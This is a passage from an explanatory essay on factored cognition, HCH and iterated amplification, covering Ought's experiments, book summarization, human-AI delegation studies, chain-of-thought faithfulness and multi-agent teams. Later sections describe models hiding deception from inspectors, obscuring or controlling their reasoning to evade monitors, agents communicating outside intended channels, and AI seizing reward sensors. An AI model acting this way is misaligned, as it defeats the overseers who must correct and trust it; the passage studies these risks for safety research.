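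Ought also tested a tree like the one in HCH. In seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, groups of seven to ten people answered questions through an app that showed each person one question or subquestion at a time. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and gave people about 90 seconds per turn. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split, so the groups solved only a few. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and tentatively called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the rush made the work harder than necessary, and that it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write instead of limiting their time.

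### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge experts' answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide what a critic thinks of a music album but may read at most 650 characters of the review, which is longer than that. Two experts have read the whole review and give different answers, but one is honest and the other is trying to fool the judge. The judge can ask up to six follow-up questions, and a different judge settles each of those in the same way. The experts can't misquote the review, so quotations are the only thing every judge can rely on. As in approval-based amplification, a judge only has to recognise the better answer.

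Ought (2020) reported a simpler version in detail. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined the subclaims. Each judge saw a single step. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

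| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results. In the last row, the best rule accepted a step if roughly the lowest judgement of it was above 23%. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The result depended so heavily on the rule because judges disagreed widely about individual steps, even though each argument had only one to five steps. The experiment was also too small to show whether adding subclaims helped.

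Many mistakes came from reading a quote out of context. Let S be a false claim, q a quote that seems to support it, and t the whole review. In the troublesome cases,

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

One such claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the quotes, the characters were "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were immature adults (one had finished college), but the evidence was scattered, and no short quote could correct the impression.

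Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals. Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and judges had overlooked this kind of gap in eight of them. Letting experts write rebuttals in their own words might fix many of these cases.

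True claims were rejected for a different reason. In half of the twelve wrongly rejected under the same setting, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer might spend a paragraph describing a character's daily humiliations and leave readers with a good opinion of the film without directly praising it. Ought expected larger trees to help with this and hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, but it ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

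### Summarising whole books

The largest early test with human labels was an OpenAI project that Christiano co-managed. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then each group of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary was left. The program also showed the model the summaries of earlier parts as context.

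People first wrote summaries for the model to copy, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The researchers used those comparisons to train a reward model. Splitting the books into small tasks saved a lot of labour. A person took over 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book, more than 50 times as long as one small task. In the time people spent producing about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

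The study also provides evidence about whether to train models by imitation or approval. On single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly did better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and people made comparisons about three times as fast as demonstrations.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

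Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than any of the individual steps. Errors accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries, and the training did little to stop them. People rated each summary only against the text the model had been given, which, above the bottom level, was its own earlier summaries. If one of those confused two characters, a summary that repeated the confusion could still get a good rating. Wu and colleagues would have liked people to check the original text, but the model couldn't take in enough text at once to do the same. People also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the training signal got worse at higher levels. Training on every level worked no better than training on only the opening passages and the first summary that combined them.

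The program lost some meaning when it split up the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where an early detail becomes important only later, and with love or resentment that builds through moments too small for any chapter summary to mention. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency.

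Nonfiction was easier to summarize. The six nonfiction books in the test ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by the average rating of the model's summaries. Six books are weak evidence, but the ranking fits the idea that some material is easier to divide into pieces. A chapter of history can more often be understood on its own than a chapter of a novel.

People supervised a very long task here by supervising its parts, but they did not have to decide how to divide it. The program split every book by the same fixed rule.

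### When an AI hands out the subtasks

In two studies from 2026, the AI split up the problems and people were given the pieces it was unsure about. Both studies tested whether people and AI together could catch more mistakes than either alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and flagged those where its confidence was below 80%. Members of the public answered the flagged ones, about a fifth of all subtasks, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

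| Type of question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Facts to look up on the web | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

On the long texts, the model flagged only 0.5% of the subtasks, so people's answers to flagged subtasks can explain little of the gain. The fall on graduate-level science may reflect who took part, since someone without physics training is unlikely to know the hardest parts of a physics question. The samples were also tiny, with about 15 science questions and 30 deception questions.

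The failure on deception had a clearer cause. People had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model split up the topic of the conversation instead. For a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening advice, so nobody was asked to judge the AI's behavior. The same thing could happen in HCH if the person at the top forgot to pass on the purpose of a question, since nobody below could supply it.

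*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by having the model first state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. The study was much larger, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, many of them about unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered each subtask several times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others blank. It then split unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review. Three raters worked on each question, and the study used their most common answer.

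The repair seems to have helped on some tasks. On transcripts of AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging their task, individual raters were right 56.0% of the time alone and 68.6% with delegation, though Gemini alone scored 71.7%. On a test of whether an AI's message was deceptive, accuracy rose only from 45.8% to 47.9%.

With delegated subtasks, raters' accuracy across all the questions rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the roughly 1,450 questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, or from about 520 correct answers to about 315. The overall gain came from about 290 extra correct answers on questions Gemini also got right, where an overseer adds nothing. On one set of unsafe plans for household robots, the share that raters correctly refused fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

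This comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in a separate online study and had no record of assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed. On the robot plans, 11 people worked alone and 43 worked with delegation. On questions about cultural knowledge, an early version of the analysis discarded 25.8% of the unaided responses because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of those with delegation. This accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on those questions until the researchers fixed it. A two-point rise in the average is therefore weak evidence of a benefit. The opposite changes on questions Gemini got right and those it got wrong are harder to explain by a difference in ability between the groups, because more able raters should have done better on both.

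The most likely explanation is that people went along with the answers already on the screen. On the cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blank subtasks. The raters were mostly reviewing the AI's work, though they were supposed to supply what it lacked. Measuring confidence by how consistently the model repeats an answer makes this worse, because a mistake it makes every time is treated as a confident answer and filled in.

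Xu and colleagues saw no such pattern with delegated subtasks. They did see it when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers, which helped significantly only when the AI was right. They attribute the contrast to people given subtasks not seeing the model's answers, but elsewhere they say these people did see them. So it is unclear whether hiding the answers would protect an overseer's judgement.

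Besides the problem of deference, splitting one question into subtasks gave the raters more ways to go wrong than the model had. The question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director. One had seen Refn's name in the first round, at 60% confidence, but lost it in the second.

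### Whether most problems can be split

Wentworth doubts that people can split most hard problems into pieces. In a post he described as deliberately one-sided, he argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to draw clean boundaries between their jobs. He thought anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would have predicted how the relay turned out. A player had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Ought's account is more mixed, and describes players on one puzzle quickly building on each other's work.

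One of his examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows the business's goals and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve this problem, but he sees no good general solution.

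This is a high bar, since amplification makes progress if the owner and the lawyer write a better contract together than either would alone, and they presumably do. But if divided work always falls short of what one mind that knows both subjects could do, developers will be tempted to train that mind directly. Wentworth concludes that the approach needs the large majority of real problems to be divisible, so a steady supply of counterexamples is enough to show that it fails.

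A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams explained why the divisions fail. Ten people can design a better product than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole. The best solution to a laser problem may be a different algorithm, which nobody will find if one person sees only the laser and another only the software. The commenter wrote that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each worked a tenth as long.

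Wei Dai objected that copies of one person would not have the conflicting interests found in a firm. He based this on economic theories of how firms are organised and why markets waste resources. He argued that without conflicting interests, most of the waste those theories describe would disappear, and large hierarchical firms would be hard to explain.

Wentworth answered that people who share an aim still have to find out what matters to whom. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other to be honest, but they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped. Dai accepted that it takes effort to work out how much a choice burdens other people, but said that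 a tree with unlimited free labour could do that work. He was still sceptical of HCH overall.

The relay player who inherited ten pages of notes said that it felt like returning to one's own project after a break and struggling because one hadn't written down what to do next. People who return to their own work share every aim with their earlier selves but still have this difficulty, which hints that copies of one person would have it too. Shared aims would remove rivalry and deceit from a tree, but each copy would still need time to understand the problem.

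Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had foreseen the relay's difficulties before anyone played, predicting that one of the harder puzzles would take more than fifty times as long as he would need alone and might never be solved. He was nevertheless more hopeful about HCH, partly because a single model fills every role in it. Developers could work out a good procedure once and use it in every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Ought's players had little chance to develop such a procedure, since most worked on only a few puzzles and it took several attempts to learn to leave their work in good order for the next person. Wentworth accepted Shah's point and said researchers should prioritize testing such procedures on people.

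## What an overseer can read, and what distillation hides

Ought's experiments left a written record of every step, so the researchers could trace a failed program to one line of code or a wrong verdict to a quote read out of context. Developers who want to trace an AI's mistakes in the same way can examine three things in iterated amplification: the transcript of a single amplification step, the full tree of questions beneath an answer, and the trained model.

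### Transcripts and trees

A transcript is short and written in ordinary language, so a reader can check whether the person's conclusion follows from the subanswers. Missing questions are harder to notice. In one of the 2026 studies, a model split up a conversation about gardening and left out the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

The transcript also doesn't show how the model, X, reached each subanswer, because X gives each one in a single step. If a reader doubts X's estimate of what a transit system would cost, a person can work through that subquestion with X's help and produce a second transcript. But the second transcript shows how the person and X would reach an estimate together, and X may have reached its own differently.

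If people did this for every subquestion, and then for the subquestions of those, the result would be the full tree. A reader could open any part of it but could never read it all. The tree of five questions each and ten levels described earlier contains 12,207,031 people. Suppose a reviewer checks the work of 1,000 of them at random. If exactly one person in the tree did something bad, the reviewer's chance of finding it is

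1,000 / 12,207,031 ≈ 0.008%

If 0.1% of them did, which is about 12,000 people, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

These checks take 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Checking 3,000 people would raise the 63% to 95%. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a tree is generally sound, but they offer almost no protection against one persuasive message that decides the final answer.

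A reviewer could instead start at the top, open the subanswer that looks most doubtful, and repeat. The reviewer would reach the bottom after reading only 11 people's work, but would find the fault only if the subanswer leading to it looked the most doubtful at every level. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can locate, would also pass this check.

### What the trained model keeps

Training never produces the full tree, and X learns only from questions and their final answers, without the subquestions in between. Christiano and colleagues say the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that X might solve the task in a totally different way.

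The permutation task shows how this could happen. When the question is where someone ends up after 13 moves, X learns only that the answer is, say, seat 40. It might learn to halve the number of moves, as the hand-written algorithm does, or to look for loops. If four moves bring a person back to where they started, then 13 moves lead to the same seat as one, because 13 = 3 × 4 + 1. Both methods give the right answer every time, so the researchers can't tell from the answers alone which one X uses.

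Christiano and colleagues wanted X to have this freedom. They point out that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole, and they expected X to learn shortcuts for considering it as a whole. But X then becomes more efficient by departing from the steps that people can read, so people can learn less from the transcripts about how X works as it improves on the decomposition.

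This greatly weakens the claim that iterated amplification is interpretable. The finished model is a black box, much like a network trained to copy people directly. Developers can still inspect the training target, which is the process that produced the answers X learned from. For example, they might notice that the person comparing transit designs never asks about disruption during construction, and change the instructions before the next round. Developers studying recordings of human planners could see that the planners' forecasts were too high, but often couldn't tell which step of their reasoning went wrong.

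A model trained on a good target can still learn the wrong goal, as the CoinRun experiment showed. Reading the transcripts helps with outer alignment but does little for inner alignment.

### Inspecting the network during training

Hubinger pairs imitative amplification with two possible remedies, both of which use the amplified system to inspect models. In the first, intermittent oversight, the person examines each newer model that replaces the one they consult, with help from the previous version. They check for deception or other dangerous behaviour, using tools for reading the network and inputs designed to provoke such behaviour. If the new model fails, the developers stop and either fix the problem or try another approach.

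The inspector is always at least as capable as the system whose answers the new model learned to copy. But the new model might surpass the inspector by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks it has to find one for the method to be practical. The inspection also comes after a period of training, so a model that became deceptive during that period may already be hiding the evidence.

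Relaxed adversarial training is meant to prevent this by making inspection part of training. The loss then measures both how far the model's answers are from the amplified system's and how likely the amplified system estimates the model is to do something catastrophic. Every update pushes the model away from whatever worries the overseer, ideally before any deception develops. This takes more of the overseer's time, but the model becomes more likely to pass inspection because it is now trained to do so.

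That reward is also the main danger, because a model can lower the overseer's estimate by becoming either safer or harder to understand, and training rewards both equally. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the inspection becoming the target. Hubinger suggests having the overseer check for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia, in the hope that it is harder to fake. This would still require a reliable way to detect myopia in a network.

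Both remedies therefore depend on how well people can read networks. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several ways to detect misbehaviour in the model Qwen3.6-27B. In one test, the model answered a chemistry question after the user had mentioned wanting to build a weapon. Each method had to classify the answer as one the model believed or one that was deliberately wrong. The scores below are roughly the chance that a method rates a case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than an innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5.

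| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Train a separate "observer" role within the same network to answer questions about the model | 0.907 |
| Train the model to be honest, then ask it | 0.864 |
| Have another model read the transcript of the conversation | 0.828 |
| Have another model interpret the network's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Ask the model what it did | 0.776 |

Interpreting the network's internal activity did slightly worse than reading the conversation. The observer did best, apparently because it shares the model's weights. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Training the observer also made the model reveal more when asked directly, and the score for that method rose to 0.892.

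The researchers did not test models with hidden aims, the kind Hubinger most wants to catch. One of their tests had only 40 examples. When the methods had to reason before answering, the observer did no better than an outside model reading the conversation. The researchers also advise against training a model on the observer's reports, because the model could learn to evade the observer. That advice counts against relaxed adversarial training, at least with tools like this one.

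### Keeping the steps at run time

Another way to keep the structure is never to distil the whole task into one network. The finished system would keep splitting questions while in use, and every answer would come with its own record. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for such systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022).

Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole to produce good final results, whereas they divide a process-based system's task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. A process-based question-answering system might have one network that turns the question into web searches, another that picks out relevant passages and a third that summarises them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for its own job. Each network would still be a black box, but it would have a much smaller job, and people could read everything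 that passed between the networks.

People often trust a result because of the process behind it. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well, not because they had launched dozens of earlier copies and seen the results. Policy decisions and forecasts for decades ahead are similar, since their outcomes arrive too late to train on. Supervising the process also leaves no outcome measure for the system to game.

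The parts have to keep the roles that people gave them, though. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has separate networks for representing a position, predicting how it will change and evaluating it. But DeepMind trained the three networks together to win, so what they pass to each other only has to be useful for winning, and a person may not be able to read it as a model of the game.

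Ought expects strong pressure to train a system's parts together, because this can almost always improve the system's score on some overall measure. Nobody can then understand the parts separately. In image recognition and language processing, networks trained as a whole outperformed the more structured systems that came first. Ought hoped that a process-based system might protect itself by rejecting any change that blurred the roles of its parts. One reader asked why the people running the system would include such a rule if they were under pressure to improve results. The reader thought cost was a more plausible reason for parts to stay separate, since developers could train a general vision network once and reuse it in many products.

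The reader's objection seems right, because a rule that protects readability costs performance whenever it has any effect.

### Does splitting a question make the reasoning honest?

Language models already write out reasoning steps at run time, in a chain of thought that comes before the answer. Reading a chain of thought is useful only if it is faithful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether decomposition makes it more faithful.

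"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares three ways of having an early Claude model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in a single text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it wrote subquestions, and separate copies answered them without seeing the original question. One copy answered that The Shins formed in 1996, another that Paramore formed in 2004, and the model used those answers to choose "yes".

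| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (percentage points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

The researchers planted a mistake in one step, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, the model may not be using its written reasoning. But the answer could also stay the same because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it, so this test may slightly understate how much the model uses ordinary chains of thought.

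In the last test, the user added a remark such as "I think the correct answer is B". The model often switched to the suggested answer, but the researchers never saw it mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Factored decomposition reduced this effect because the copies answering the subquestions were not given the remark. Some of the effect remained because the model still had the remark in its context when it chose the subquestions and combined the answers. A different bias, in which the correct answer to every example question was A, made little difference to any of the three methods.

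The improvement came with lower accuracy. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy that a chain of thought added. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover one 2023 model, and the researchers had no independent way to know how it reached its answers. The tests themselves are also in doubt. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) cites *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, in which Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva evaluate such tests against known answers.

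### Written reasoning in current models

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which readable reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
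- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words don't describe that computation. Researchers cut or alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests address the first two problems but not hidden codes.

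Later work mostly addresses the more practical question of whether someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model did. In late 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a set of tests for this. It found that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that reading the reasoning worked better than watching only the model's actions. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when they knew they were being monitored. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it.

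That reassurance lasted about six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes tests in which users told models how to write their reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters. When the chain of thought ran to about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed it 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one case, the user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and Astra then gave the right answer.

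OpenAI also ran the tests from Guan and colleagues, in which nobody asked the models to hide anything, and found that a monitor learned less about Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought than about Sol's. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, and much of the gap closed when its reasoning was longer. On some health questions, however, even long reasoning was misleading, because a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification.

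OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. But other developers report similar trends. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

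Decomposition makes the problem worse in one way, because its subquestions need so little reasoning that a capable model might answer each one without writing anything useful about how it did so. The messages between steps are more dependable than a chain of thought, which may be only a commentary on the model's answer, because each subanswer is an input to the next step. If a copy sees only its subquestion and the answers it receives, those messages are the only way the rest of the tree can influence it.

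### Messages outside the record

This argument holds only if the copies have no other way to communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated outside the intended channels. So an overseer who reads every visible message in a tree can't assume there are no others. Developers would have to block or record every other route, including shared files and any tools the copies can use, and then test whether the barriers work.

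Monitoring the reasoning may help catch what the barriers miss. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its monitoring system would probably have detected the agents' activity if it had been running. The shared memory in strong HCH would need particular care, since every copy can read from and write to it.

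## What decomposition costs and what it can achieve

An overseer who wants every step of a tree on record has to run the whole tree for every question. Iterated amplification avoids this through distillation, which trains a model to answer in one pass. The extra work happens during training instead, which takes people's time, many more calls to the model, and rounds that have to run one after another.

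### Running a tree or distilling it

Christiano pointed this out when he compared his approach with an older aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was to break thinking down into explicit steps that a computer could carry out. The finished system would think using those steps, so they would have to be nearly as efficient as the methods of rival AIs. In iterated amplification, the way people split questions can be far less efficient, as long as it is practical to use during training.

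In the tree described earlier, each person asks five questions and there are ten levels below the top. If a model plays every person, at one call each, answering a single top-level question takes 12,207,031 calls.

To distil the same tree, developers need 11 rounds of training, one for each level including the top. Suppose each round uses ten million training questions. For each question, the amplified system makes about six calls, one to combine the answers and five for the subquestions, and the training update costs about as much as three more. The total is

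10,000,000 × 9 × 11 = 990 million calls

After that, each answer takes one call, so distillation reduces the total number of calls after about 81 questions. The same assumptions give very different results for shallower trees.

| Levels below the top | Calls per question if the tree runs each time | Calls to train a distilled model | Questions needed before distilling is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
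| 2 | 31 | 270 million | 9 million |
| 5 | 3,906 | 540 million | about 138,000 |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | 990 million | about 81 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Each extra level makes the tree about five times as expensive to run but adds only one round of training. Distillation therefore matters most for deep trees, and it may waste money on a shallow tree that few people use.

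The calculation favors distillation by assuming that a model of fixed size can learn every level of the tree equally well. A deeper tree does more computation, so a network that has to match it in one pass may need to be larger or may get more answers wrong. Distillation also saves compute at the expense of the record of steps, which makes the resulting system harder for an overseer to inspect.

People's time is harder to estimate. In 2018, the simple algorithms that stood in for people were called between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. If people had to write 20,000 transcripts in each of 11 rounds, at 15 minutes each, that would take 55,000 hours, or 27.5 working years. That is under 2% of the time a tree of real people would need to answer a single question. But if realistic tasks needed a hundred times as many transcripts, writing them would take 2,750 working years.

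Hubinger suggests reducing the human work by letting the model play the person's part some of the time, perhaps whenever it is confident. People could then focus on the difficult cases, but no one would correct the model's confident mistakes. The 2026 study in which raters went along with an AI's filled-in answers suggests that such mistakes are common enough to matter.

Each round needs the model from the previous round, so buying more computers doesn't remove the wait between rounds. The 2018 training ran continuously, but the model still had to learn the easy questions before the harder ones. If each level took two weeks to learn, 11 levels would take about five months. A developer with a three-month lead would lose that lead unless the rounds replaced training it would have done anyway.

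### Hubinger's verdict on competitiveness

In 2020, Hubinger judged that imitative amplification would probably be affordable to train for general decision-making and similar mental work, because a model could likely learn these efficiently enough by copying people's language, including any images and video embedded in it. He thought this was unlikely for fine motor control. The method could therefore remain competitive if the main economic uses of advanced AI turned out to be mental work.

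He saw a second way for the method to become uncompetitive. If new models never became transparent enough to pass the overseer's inspections, the developers would keep stopping training, and a rival without inspections would overtake them.

Whether the finished system would be good enough depends on HCH. Hubinger's condition is that people can always break a task they can't do into easier tasks. The method will fail at any problem that needs a flash of insight no tree of people can reproduce. The condition applies only to the people who supply the training data, whom developers could select and train.

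"Always" is a demanding standard, given how badly Ought's relays went and how much each half of a contract depends on the other. Developers could accept some exceptions, as long as these didn't include the work that customers or safety researchers most needed. The standard has also risen since 2020 because leading developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning, so a system that only matched a good imitator would no longer be competitive.

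### Ideas the overseer does not understand

Byrnes raised a different objection in 2026, while trying to rescue another of Christiano's ideas, the approval-directed agent. Such an agent checks each plan against a person's present judgement before acting, instead of seeking a high rating afterwards. A plan to deceive the person scores badly because they would disapprove of it now, even if they might approve after being deceived.

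No real person could do all this checking. Byrnes points out that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that a useful amount of AI work might need billions or trillions of judgements. A learned copy of the overseer would have to make these judgements inside the AI's own thinking.

The AI is then limited by what the overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The copied overseer doesn't know what this means, so it can't tell whether the plan is worth pursuing. A person who only judges results doesn't have this problem, because they can wait and see whether the device works.

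The best reply for a defender of amplification is that the copied overseer is a person assisted by several copies of the current model. The person can ask them what the phrase means, which known physics it relies on, and what experiment would test it. If an answer is also too hard to follow, someone else can split it further. Nobody has to understand the whole plan, and a team containing several copies of a model should know at least as much as one copy does.

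This reply works for knowledge that the model can put into words. It works less well if the model has learned from thousands of experiments that some approaches tend to succeed but can't explain why, much as a translator can't always explain a choice of phrase. And if the idea is new to everyone in the tree, the tree has to develop the understanding itself. This raises again the earlier dispute over whether notes can replace the changes in a brain that keeps learning.

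Christiano accepts part of the objection. In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans, he wrote that judging proposed actions can easily make a system less competitive, because AIs will learn things about the actions' consequences that their overseers don't know. Judging outcomes avoids this loss but gives an AI a reason to seize control of the sensors or computers that record its reward, since doing so would earn the highest reward.

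At the time, he thought that judging the process was about as effective as judging outcomes in most fields, though the gap could grow quickly. He expected real systems to mix the two, with developers adjusting the balance as evidence came in. He also pointed out that a large gap would itself be a warning, because it would mean the model had learned things about the world that its overseer did not know, giving it more scope for deception.

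Byrnes calls this whole line of research a dead end. He expects systems built this way to be about as relevant to superintelligence as search engines are. This is a forecast, since nobody has tried the method at scale, but his example identifies where the method is weakest, which is work that can be judged only by its results.

### Teams of AI agents

Developers now split tasks among AI agents simply because it can improve results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one such product. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and assigns parts of it to subagents. Each subagent searches separately with its own working memory, and the lead agent combines what they find.

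On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the list among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents use about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

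Early versions of Anthropic's system divided work poorly, starting 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without giving further detail, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed this by having the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format and clear limits. The company also studied how skilled people do research and wrote their strategies into the instructions, which also specified how many subagents to use for questions of different difficulty.

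In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They allowed single agents and teams the same total number of steps to try to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of taking more steps.

| Task | Change from using a team instead of one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
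| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Everyday office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Extra computation can't explain the gain in financial analysis. One agent could study a company's regulatory filings while others studied its news and operations, and none of them needed the others' results. The Minecraft tasks had no such independent parts. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, but only the third had useful work to do.

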